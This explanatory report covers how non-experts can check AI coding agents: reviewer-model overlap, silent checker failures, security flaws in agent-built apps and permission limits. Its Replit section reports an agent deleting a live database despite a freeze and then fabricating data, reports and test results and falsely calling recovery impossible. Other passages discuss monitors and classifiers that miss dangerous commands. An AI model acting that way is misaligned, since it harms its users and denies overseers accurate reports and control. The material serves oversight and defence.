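| One | 10.3% | 21.0% |
| Two | 3.2% | 17.9% |

The second reviewer removes more than two thirds of the flawed projects that the first one left if it has no blind spot, but only about one in seven if it does. Adding more reviewers with the blind spot could not bring the figure below 16.6 percent, whereas one sentence from the secretary about September would remove that error.

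The example is deliberately simple. In practice, errors don't divide neatly into those a reviewer can find and those it can't, and fixing one error can introduce another. The size of the shared blind spot is also an assumption, though researchers have begun to measure how much models' mistakes overlap.

### How far models share their mistakes

Kim and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that compared team shapes, analysed more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmarks, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so pairing two excellent models may help less than their individual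 scores suggest.

Song tested whether two reviews find more errors when they come from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Reviewers worked in fresh sessions, without the conversation that produced the work. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

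The mixed pair may have found more errors than the pair of Claude reviews because different models miss different errors, but also because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The headline comparison also used a mixed pair that happened to score higher than most. Across the repeated runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

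The two reviewers tended to find the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 in total, but they found only 85 and both missed the other 65. Some errors are easier to find than others, which could produce this overlap even if the models were not similar.

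Reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. A different model is therefore worth using if it is good enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On code, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors than Claude, but Claude scored slightly higher because it raised fewer false alarms.

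A second review in the same conversation that produced the work scored lowest. The secretary who types "are you sure? check again" is asking for roughly this kind of review, and would do better to ask a new agent.

Withholding the original request hardly changed GPT-5.4's score, which seems to contradict the argument that reviewers need written requirements. But many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or internal contradictions, which a reviewer can find in the work itself. A reviewer can't tell from the work alone when the club's year starts. Song also scored the reviews automatically, by matching line numbers and keywords, and didn't check the matches by hand.

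*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a similar limit with more models. Five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 of them, and none found anything in 19.

### How well reviewer agents find real bugs

The best current reviewer agents find most of the bugs that programmers consider worth fixing, at least in well-known projects. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for changes that had introduced a bug. Programmers had caught half of these bugs during code review and the other half only later. The researchers gave a reviewer agent each project as it stood at the time, without telling it that anything was wrong, and the agent listed its findings in order of importance.

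Claude Opus 5 named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9 percent of 1,000 cases, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took ten minutes. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the bugs that programmers had missed in their own reviews, so people and agent together would have caught 82.1 percent. Agents were relatively better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, while people found more of the problems that make code hard to maintain.

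This is the strongest case for automated review, especially for a club with no programmer, where the alternative to an imperfect reviewer is no reviewer. An earlier study by McAleese and colleagues (2024) supports a similar case, finding that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports.

The models' performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on a large company's private code, which they could not have seen in training. This was partly because fewer of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines. The odds of catching a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that required knowing the project, reading other files, or running the program. The leak of medical notes is the kind that is harder to catch, because a reviewer checking the staff pages would also have to look at the storage.

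Reviewers were also worse at checking large changes and bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer focuses on whether a fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. Agents were sometimes misled by a false description or comment in the code, and they rarely ran code. Even Claude Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its turns. Asking the reviewer to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and cost a tenth more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7 percent but cost more than five times as much.

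Other tests give much lower figures, mainly because they set a different task. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects, but the two standard setups it tested could not run code or use tools. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole projects instead of one change at a time, and the best found 20.8 percent of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. A panel of models, checked against a human grader, confirmed 84 percent of the agents' other findings as bugs. The secretary could therefore get a long list of real faults that leaves out the one members will complain about.

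A review can therefore contain many sensible comments and still miss the main problem. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) examined 779 cases in which eight agents missed a known security flaw. In about two thirds of them, the agent had reported a different problem in the same file. That report was plausible, so a non-expert reading it would see no sign of the missed flaw.

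Reviewers also reject good work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 97 percent of faulty tasks and rejects 10 percent of sound ones. If 3 percent of tasks are faulty, it would reject about 29 faulty tasks and 97 sound ones out of every thousand tasks, so about three out of four rejections would be mistaken. The secretary can't judge each rejection as a programmer could, so another agent has to do it, preferably by demonstrating the fault on the running site.

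### When a checker fails without anyone noticing

A checker can miss an error it is capable of finding because it never ran. Jarmak treats a checker's ability and whether it runs as separate problems, and an experiment in mathematics shows how easily people confuse them. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a team of agents to work on an open problem. No program could check the agents' informal proofs, so three models from different companies reviewed them, and all three had to approve a proof.

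Twelve proofs reached the reviewers, and none was approved. But in ten of those cases, the Claude reviewer had returned an error or an answer that the software could not read. The software recorded this as a rejection, so those ten proofs could not have passed however good they were. The runs finished normally, and their results looked just like real rejections.

Two sensible rules together produced a checker that could only reject work. One required unanimous approval, and the other withheld approval if a reviewer failed to read the work. Counting a crashed reviewer as an approval would be worse, so the software needs a third result, "not checked", displayed where someone will see it.

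The experiment also gives some support for using different models. The Gemini reviewer approved three proofs that claimed to solve the problem, calling one "mathematically rigorous", while the GPT reviewer rejected all three. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced three solutions. But no expert examined those proofs, and a second Gemini review might also have rejected them.

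The reviews also caused a problem. The system saved useful intermediate results from both the proofs and the reviews for later agents. Of the 93 saved results, 24 came from criticisms of rejected proofs. Some were true only under an assumption that the reviewer was disproving, but the system stored them as established facts. Later agents came across most of them, although Xu and colleagues could not show that this did any harm. Something similar could happen on the club's site if a reviewer's remark that "under this design, fees run from June" ended up in the file of standing instructions.

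### A healthcare platform run by someone without software training

Ferris and Bonilla describe a user with no formal training in software engineering who relied on tests, monitors and reviewer agents in a working business. She used agents to build a healthcare practice a software platform that she could not have written herself. The platform helps with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and has background functions such as access control, backups and audits. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her answers with six months of decision logs, incident records and other project documents.

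She had not planned the process in advance but added to it as things went wrong. By the end, a typical change went through these steps:

1. The coding agent reread the project's rulebook, task lists and saved procedures, because each session started fresh.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests.
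4. Another agent, which had not seen the development conversation, reviewed the change.
5. The change went to staging, a private copy of the platform, where the operator tried it herself.
6. The change reached real users only after she had explicitly approved it.

She could also order audits in which new agents searched larger parts of the system for problems the normal reviews had missed. For difficult decisions she consulted what the researchers call a council, made up of Claude, Gemini and GPT models. Each model answered the same question without seeing the others' replies, and gave a recommendation with reasons and risks. When someone confirmed a fault, the coding agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. The agents could propose lessons for the rulebook, but she decided which to keep. The agents never had access to the practice's real data.

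The researchers then compared her checks with four outside references that she had not used in building them: two lists of common security risks in web software, a list of dangerous programming weaknesses, and the security rule of US health-privacy law. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82.1 percent. This is a good result for someone without training, but it means only that a relevant check existed for each of those items, not that the checks worked or that the platform was secure. The references are also public, so the models that helped write the checks may well have learned from them.

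Several of the safeguards turned out to be faulty themselves.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed. |
| An audit | It stopped running and reported no failure. |
| A report on the checks | It calculated the pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total. |
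| A monitor with an automatic repair | It mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. |

The backup monitors relied on a proxy signal, and anyone who saw only their reports had no reason to doubt them. The pass rate is just as easy to misread. If four of 20 checks crash and the other 16 pass, the report shows 100 percent. Someone with no technical knowledge would understand a line reading "16 passed, 4 did not run".

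Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures. Does the check measure the intended outcome or a convenient substitute? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results stay visible? Could a wrong result cause harm before anyone has looked at it? The operator could have asked all four without reading code, though she would have needed an agent's help to answer some.

Staging worked well for the things the operator could see and try. The clearest failures were in things that no page displays, such as backups and whether audits ran. The separate reviewers did not solve this problem, partly because they came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code and may have missed the same problems. They also gave her more reports to judge.

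The study covers one person's experience with one platform and doesn't compare her way of working with another, so it can't show that her process reduced defects or would suit anyone else. Her account may also be too favourable, because she helped create both the software and the process for checking it. The recorded failures are more convincing than the successes because they are specific and neither she nor the researchers had an obvious reason to invent them.

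### Planting a fault to test the test

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. To check a test, she had the failure it was meant to detect recreated on purpose, and confirmed that the test failed.

Mutation testing is a systematic version of this. A tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they didn't detect the change. The share of changes the tests detect is a rough measure of how thorough they are.

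On the club's site, the secretary might say, "In the private copy, let ordinary members read the medical notes. Run the tests and show me which one fails. Then undo the change and run them again." At least one test should fail the first time, and all should pass the second. If everything passes both times, no test checks the coaches' rule, regardless of earlier reports.

A non-expert can ask for this because describing a fault requires knowing the club, not the code. The secretary knows which mistakes would be serious, such as charging a family twice, losing a registration, or showing a child's address to strangers. The result is also easy to understand, since a test either passes or fails.

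The secretary still depends on an agent to plant the fault and report the result honestly. She can confirm that the fault is there by opening the private copy, logging in as an ordinary member and checking that the notes are now readable. A new agent should plant the fault, because the one that wrote the tests might choose a fault they already catch. It should work in the private copy, so that the fault never reaches the members if someone forgets to undo it.

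A test that passes this trial may still miss other faults. It might detect when ordinary members can read the notes on the page but miss a direct request to the storage. The secretary would need to plant that fault separately, and might not know it exists. The secretary can check the test against more faults by asking a reviewer agent to list ways the rule could break, then planting several of them.

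The same method works on reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends testing them on known defects before relying on them. Someone could plant ten faults in the private copy, ask a new agent for an ordinary review, and count how many it reports. Such a small trial is better for identifying bad reviewers than for confirming good ones, because a reviewer that finds seven of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent for faults of that kind.

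*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks to test whether agents cheat. Software can detect when an agent uses one, so no person or model has to look for cheating in the record.

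## Defects that reach the finished software

Applications built almost entirely by agents usually go online with at least one security flaw. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 such applications in public use and found flaws in 182, or 91 percent.

### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. They kept projects that an agent had started and where agents had made at least 90 percent of the saved changes and written at least 90 percent of the lines. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. Of the web applications, 984 were online, and they picked 200 of those at random.

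Two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, using different security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that an agent had not introduced, which left 2,125. Another agent then tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and two of the researchers checked what remained by hand. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, so nearly half of the 2,125 were not confirmed. A club secretary who asked an agent for a similar audit would get the list without the manual check.

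The researchers rated 66 percent of the flaws critical or high. Half of the flawed applications had six or more. These were the five most common kinds:

| Kind of flaw | What it could mean on the club's site | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | A member can read or change someone else's record | 64.0% |
| Injection | Text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command | 54.0% |
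| Authentication failure | Someone can log in without proving who they are | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failure | The site stores passwords or keys in a readable form | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | A setting leaves part of the site open to strangers | 36.5% |

The researchers selected projects by how much of the code agents had written, which doesn't show how skilled the owners were. Some owners were probably programmers who could have checked the code but didn't. All the projects were public on GitHub, and the findings might not apply to a club's private site. The flaws found in the code are well established, since both researchers had to agree that each one was exploitable.

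Deng and colleagues also traced how each flaw arose. In 55.5 percent of cases, the code broke a security rule that the request did not mention, such as the need to check permissions on the server. Another 8.4 percent came from repairs. In one application, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second login with a fixed username and password written into the code. A secretary who reports the error and then finds that login works has no reason to suspect that the second login exists.

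### How one member can read another's record

A missing access rule can go unnoticed on the club's site even if every page works. Suppose Anna and Ben are both members.

1. Anna logs in with her password. The site gives her browser a token, a piece of text that proves who she is.
2. She opens "My details". Her browser sends the token and asks for record 41, which is hers.
3. The site checks that the token is genuine and returns record 41.
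4. Anna changes 41 to 42 in the request. The token is still genuine, so the site returns Ben's address and medical notes.

The site checked who Anna was but never checked whether record 42 belonged to her. No button opens another member's record, so the secretary can log in as Anna, click on everything, and see only Anna's details. A test that checks whether each member can open their own record also passes. The fix is a short condition in the code, but it has to apply everywhere the site returns records, including downloads and search results.

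Many sites built with Lovable keep their data in Supabase, a database service that browsers can query directly. Rules called row-level security decide which rows each person may read. If those rules are missing, a stranger may be able to read the data without an account. An official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes this flaw in sites that Lovable had generated up to April 2025 and scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the record, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, which would make the secretary responsible for a rule they had never heard of.

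### A login that accepts any password

In another application from the audit, the login code looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking a password. A comment said to add password checking once the database had somewhere to store passwords, but this never happened. The researchers found 50 flaws that came from unfinished work of this kind and rated 90 percent of them critical or high severity.

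A team of agents could easily make this mistake on the club's site. The brief for the member records lists names, contact details and medical notes, but no passwords. The accounts worker has nowhere to store passwords, so it writes a temporary login that accepts any password, and reports that login works. The secretary enters the right email address and password, and gets in. Anyone could find the defect by typing a wrong password, but people rarely test a login that way.

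Agents also added protection in one place and missed others. In one application, an agent added a check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. At the club, a worker might hide medical notes on the staff page but leave them in the coaches' list, which anyone can download.

### Six applications built twice

A plain request for security can prevent many of these flaws. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, build six small web applications twice each, including a shop, a blog and an administrator's dashboard. The second request was the same except for an added section of general security requirements, such as checking every user's access to each resource and never writing passwords or keys into the code.

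The six applications built without that section had 51 confirmed findings, 13 of them of critical or high severity. The six built with it had 24, none of them critical or high. In every pair, the application built with the section had fewer findings.

The worst flaw was in a task manager, where the agent had written the secret key for signing login tokens into the code. Anyone who learned the key could make a valid token for any user and take over that account. Only manual testing confirmed the flaw. The most severe alert from the automatic scanners was a false alarm. Of the 75 findings, 28 came only from tools that read the code, 24 only from tools that probe the running site, and 11 only from manual tests. The meaning of "the security scan passed" therefore depends heavily on which scan was run.

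Twelve programs are too few to show how often such flaws occur in general. Two of the six ordinary versions had a critical flaw, and even with a random sample, that result would leave the true share anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. These six were not chosen at random, because Andročec designed them to include risky features such as file uploads and payments. One model built each version once, and a second attempt might have turned out differently. Andročec was also the only person who judged the findings. The 51 findings include many minor settings problems, some caused by the test setup.

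### Which instructions helped

Deng and colleagues tested a wider range of requests, with many more runs. They took 70 of the flaws from their audit, returned each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times with each of eight setups.

| Change from the basic setup | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra, short request) | 25.7% |
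| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |

Telling the agent that the code must be ready for production takes no technical knowledge, and it more than halved the rate. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. The result for detailed technical requests is worrying for teams because an orchestrator's briefs may resemble those requests more than a user's short message, though the researchers did not test such briefs. From the records, they concluded that the agent followed detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. The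 section Andročec added was also detailed, but it spelled out the security requirements.

The flaw came back in 434 runs altogether, and in 90 of them the agent had recognised the risk. It often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. In a team, the user would see such a warning only if the orchestrator included it in its summary.

### The Replit database deletion

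The best-known incident happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days building a web application for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he worked entirely through Replit and its agent. He told the agent to freeze the code. When he came back, it had deleted the live database (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

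The agent's reports made matters worse. Tom's Hardware, citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent had invented data earlier in the project. Lemkin said that after the deletion it fabricated reports and user data to cover up what had happened, and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also lists fabricated test results. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

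Lemkin could have checked the claim about recovery without reading any code. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, but the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, describes the loss as permanent.

It was harder for him to know that the freeze was only an instruction and could not stop the agent from deleting the database. Restricting the agent's permissions would have prevented the deletion.

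### Private records on public pages

In the cases that came to light in 2026, the agents mostly built what people had asked for, but outsiders could open it. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. That data included a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and conversations with patients at a long-term care home for children. Axios itself opened several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal finances.

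According to the researchers, some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive replied that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had published them deliberately. Both replies have some merit, since a public page is not necessarily a leak. But an employee who builds an internal tool and opens it while logged in sees the same screens whether or not strangers can open it. Opening the address in a private browser window takes no skill and would reveal this kind of mistake.

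Using the finished software would not reveal every kind of defect. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he had written none of its code. The security company Wiz found that a misconfigured Supabase database let anyone read and change everything in it, as wiwi (2026) recounts in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*. The database held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which a stranger could use to impersonate any agent on the site. The site worked, and the founder could not have seen from its pages that the database was open.

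In the autumn, the security company Claroc reported that 35,578 applications made with Grok's Build mode opened without a login, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026). Many were harmless, but one contained an intensive-care patient's clinical briefing.

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the German security company Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase and found that 24,664 sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in. That alone is not a flaw, because a public list of training times also comes from a database. But in 7,403 projects, about one in five of those examined, the entries included email addresses, though some of these may be public contacts. The count covers only what a page sends when it first loads, so it would miss a site that releases a person's record only on request.

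### How human-written code compares

People make all of these mistakes too, and studies disagree about whether agents make more of them. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the largest matched comparison, compared 787,562 functions written by people with versions that older GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote from descriptions of those functions. Automatic scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java code. In C, where memory-handling mistakes are a common danger, the human code had more of the severe problems.

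*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) is more favourable to the models. In real projects, scanners raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-generated code, compared with 13.56 for human code. The rate of high-risk alerts was about the same for both.

Both studies rely on scanners, which underestimated the severity of the worst flaw in Andročec's test. Neither compares whole applications built by non-experts with applications built by professional teams. Deng and colleagues present their figures beside those from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common security risks. Broken access control affected 64 percent of the applications in their study and 3.74 percent of those in OWASP's data, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the applications and detection methods were so different.

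Some sites built without AI also have open databases. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, reports that the security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, however they were built, and found 16,326 with tables anyone could read.

The clearer difference is that a professional team normally reviews its code and runs other checks before release. Half of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected went from first to last saved change in about eight days or less, which leaves little time for such checks. A non-expert user also cannot carry them out alone.

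### Whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes

There are signs that AI-generated code is becoming more secure, but slowly and unevenly. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models the same 500 programming requests. GPT-4o produced vulnerable code for 62.4 percent of them, the later GPT-4.1 for 54.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven, for 48.4 percent. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), Invicti's study of more than 20,000 generated applications, also found that security had improved since the early days of AI code, although several weaknesses remained very common.

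Other results show little or no gain. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's report that 45 percent of AI-generated samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, moving from the weakest GPT-5.6 model to the middle one helped a lot, but moving from the middle one to the strongest did not help. The three models belong to one generation, so these results show the effect of capability more than of time.

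Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen because it tends to produce flawed code. Scanners found security problems in about a third of its answers. That figure overstates the rate for ordinary work because of how the tasks were chosen, but it shows that the problems had not disappeared. None of these comparisons includes the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2.

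The number of published flaws has still risen. Researchers at Georgia Tech traced 6 newly published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools in January 2026 and 35 in March, according to SoftwareSeni. They estimate they can identify only 10 to 20 percent of the true total, because most AI-assisted code carries no label. People are also publishing far more of this code, and researchers may be looking harder, so the rise does not mean that the code is getting worse.

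Safer default settings may help some users sooner than better models will. Supabase stopped opening new tables to outside requests by default on 30 October 2026, according to Abbi Labs. Existing tables keep their old access, so a club that built its site that summer would still have to check its tables.

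## Which decisions should wait for a person

An orchestrator building the club's site makes hundreds of choices, and the secretary can give real attention to only a few of them. Most can go ahead without anyone, because a mistake stays in staging and is cheap to undo. A few could do so much damage that no agent should have the means to carry them out, whatever its instructions. The secretary's approval is most useful for steps in between, which the club may want but which affect its members, money or rules. For the club, the division might look like this:

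| | The orchestrator may do this alone | The secretary must approve this | No agent has the means to do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete sample records in staging | Remove former members from the live site | Delete the live database or its backups |
| Release | Publish a new version in staging | Move that version to the live site | Change the live site without going through staging |
| Spending | Run trial payments that move no money | Sign up for a paid service | Exceed the spending cap or draw on the club's bank account |
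| Personal data | Work with invented members | Collect a new kind of information, or show it to a new group | Read real medical notes |
| Permissions | Give a worker less access | Connect the site to a new outside service | Widen its own access |
| Tests and lasting instructions | Add a test | Remove or loosen a test, or change a club rule in the standing instructions | Edit the secretary's own copy of the rules |

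The changes in the last row are easy to underrate because they look like housekeeping. If a worker deletes a failing test, the secretary still reads that all tests pass. If someone adds a false sentence to the standing instructions, it reaches most later workers.

Claude Code sorts actions in a similar way, but for programmers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit anything in the project folder without a check on each action. An automatic classifier judges riskier steps, such as running commands, using outside services and starting workers. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere and publishing straight to a live site. Anthropic allows edits in the project folder because users can review them later in the project's history. The secretary can't review them, and a project's tests are normally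 in that folder, so a non-expert needs a stricter rule for tests than a programmer does.

### Limits that need no judgement from the user

An instruction did not stop Replit's agent from deleting Jason Lemkin's database. A real limit removes the ability to act.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code could start out by asking users to approve its commands because its typical user was a programmer who understood them. Most users of Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, don't understand such commands. When approving an action takes expertise that the typical user lacks, Anthropic recommends a boundary that is "absolute and always-on". Cowork therefore runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that by default can reach little beyond the folder the user has chosen. One setting lets the agent read and change the files in a folder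 but not delete them.

For the club, the most useful limit is a restricted credential. A credential is the password or key that software uses to prove it may access a service. If the agents hold only the key to the staging database, a mistaken deletion there removes only fake member records. The hosting service keeps the key to the live site and uses it only when the secretary presses the button to publish, so no agent can skip the approval. When a task needs more access, someone can issue a key for that one service and revoke it afterwards. Anthropic advises running unfamiliar outside tools on fake data first, and staging is a good place to do that.

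Backups limit the damage if a bad change reaches the live site. They have to be in an account that no agent has the key to, and someone has to have successfully restored the site from one. The club then knows roughly how much it could lose to a bad deletion, perhaps one day's registrations and an evening's work. Backups don't help with a leak, because the club can't make a medical note private again after a stranger has read it.

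A spending cap should be set with the company that bills for the service, for instance as a prepaid balance or a monthly maximum in the account settings. A cap written into a brief is only an instruction, which the agents may not follow. Setting the cap there matters more with a team, because several agents can use up tokens all night while the person overseeing them sleeps.

Well-chosen limits on what agents can do also reduce how often they ask for permission. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, a restricted area where commands could change the project's files but had no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 percent.

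Someone has to set up these limits, however, and a secretary who leaves that to the orchestrator is letting an agent set its own limits. Using the product's default settings or having a programmer spend an hour on the setup would be safer. The limits also restrict only what agents do while they work. They don't stop the finished site from sending medical notes to strangers, because the site is meant to send records to visitors.

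### What happens when people get too many requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

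Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a gradual loss of attention known as approval fatigue.

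Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. A secretary responsible for children's medical notes might examine each request more carefully than the testers did, but would understand less of it.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. On the club's site, "tidy up the member list" could similarly be taken as permission to delete everyone who hasn't paid.

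When agents work in a team, it is harder to trace what the user agreed to. A classifier monitoring a worker receives the orchestrator's instructions where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore also checks each task when the orchestrator assigns it, while it can still be recognised as an agent's choice. Another check reviews the worker's actions at the end, but it only adds a warning to the result.

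People pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also written in prose and describe what the user will get, so the secretary can judge much of a plan but almost nothing in a command.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The secretary could easily let the agent run without approval, but could not as easily interrupt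 it at the right time, because that depends on noticing that it has gone wrong. Anthropic also doubts that this style of supervision will work well with teams of agents.

### A rule for when to ask

If each extra question makes people less careful with the next, an orchestrator needs a way to choose its questions. Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software in 1999, arguing that a program should weigh the expected benefit of acting against the cost of interrupting the user. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, extend his approach to coding agents. For a single question, a simple version is to ask when

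p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, and d is the chance that this user's answer would correct it. L is the loss if the wrong decision stands, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, a wrong decision stands only when the answer fails to correct it, so the expected loss is p(1 − d)L + c. Asking has the lower expected loss when pdL is greater than c.

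Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong decision would cost $2,000, and interrupting the secretary costs $5. These figures and the values of d below are invented.

| Question | Who answers | d | Expected benefit | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fee paid in June cover next season? | The secretary | 0.9 | $90 | $5 |
| Should this table use row-level security? | The secretary | 0.02 | $2 | $5 |
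| Should this table use row-level security? | A reviewer agent | 0.6 | $60 | $3 |

The orchestrator should ask the secretary about the fee but not about row-level security, the database's access rules. If the database decision goes unchecked, the club still bears the full expected loss of $100. A low d means that the secretary is the wrong person to ask, so the orchestrator should send the question to a checker with a better chance of answering it. The $3 in the table is about what a review by Claude Opus 5 cost in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

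Asking the wrong person can do harm, because the answer may turn a right decision into a wrong one. The rule leaves out this risk. Suppose the secretary, unsure what the question means, overturns 4 percent of the agent's correct choices on technical matters. That adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.04 × $2,000, or $76, for a question worth $2.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of clarification as the expected loss without it minus the cost of asking. This formula leaves out d, so it works only for users who can answer whatever the agent asks. It would put the value of asking the secretary about row-level security at $95.

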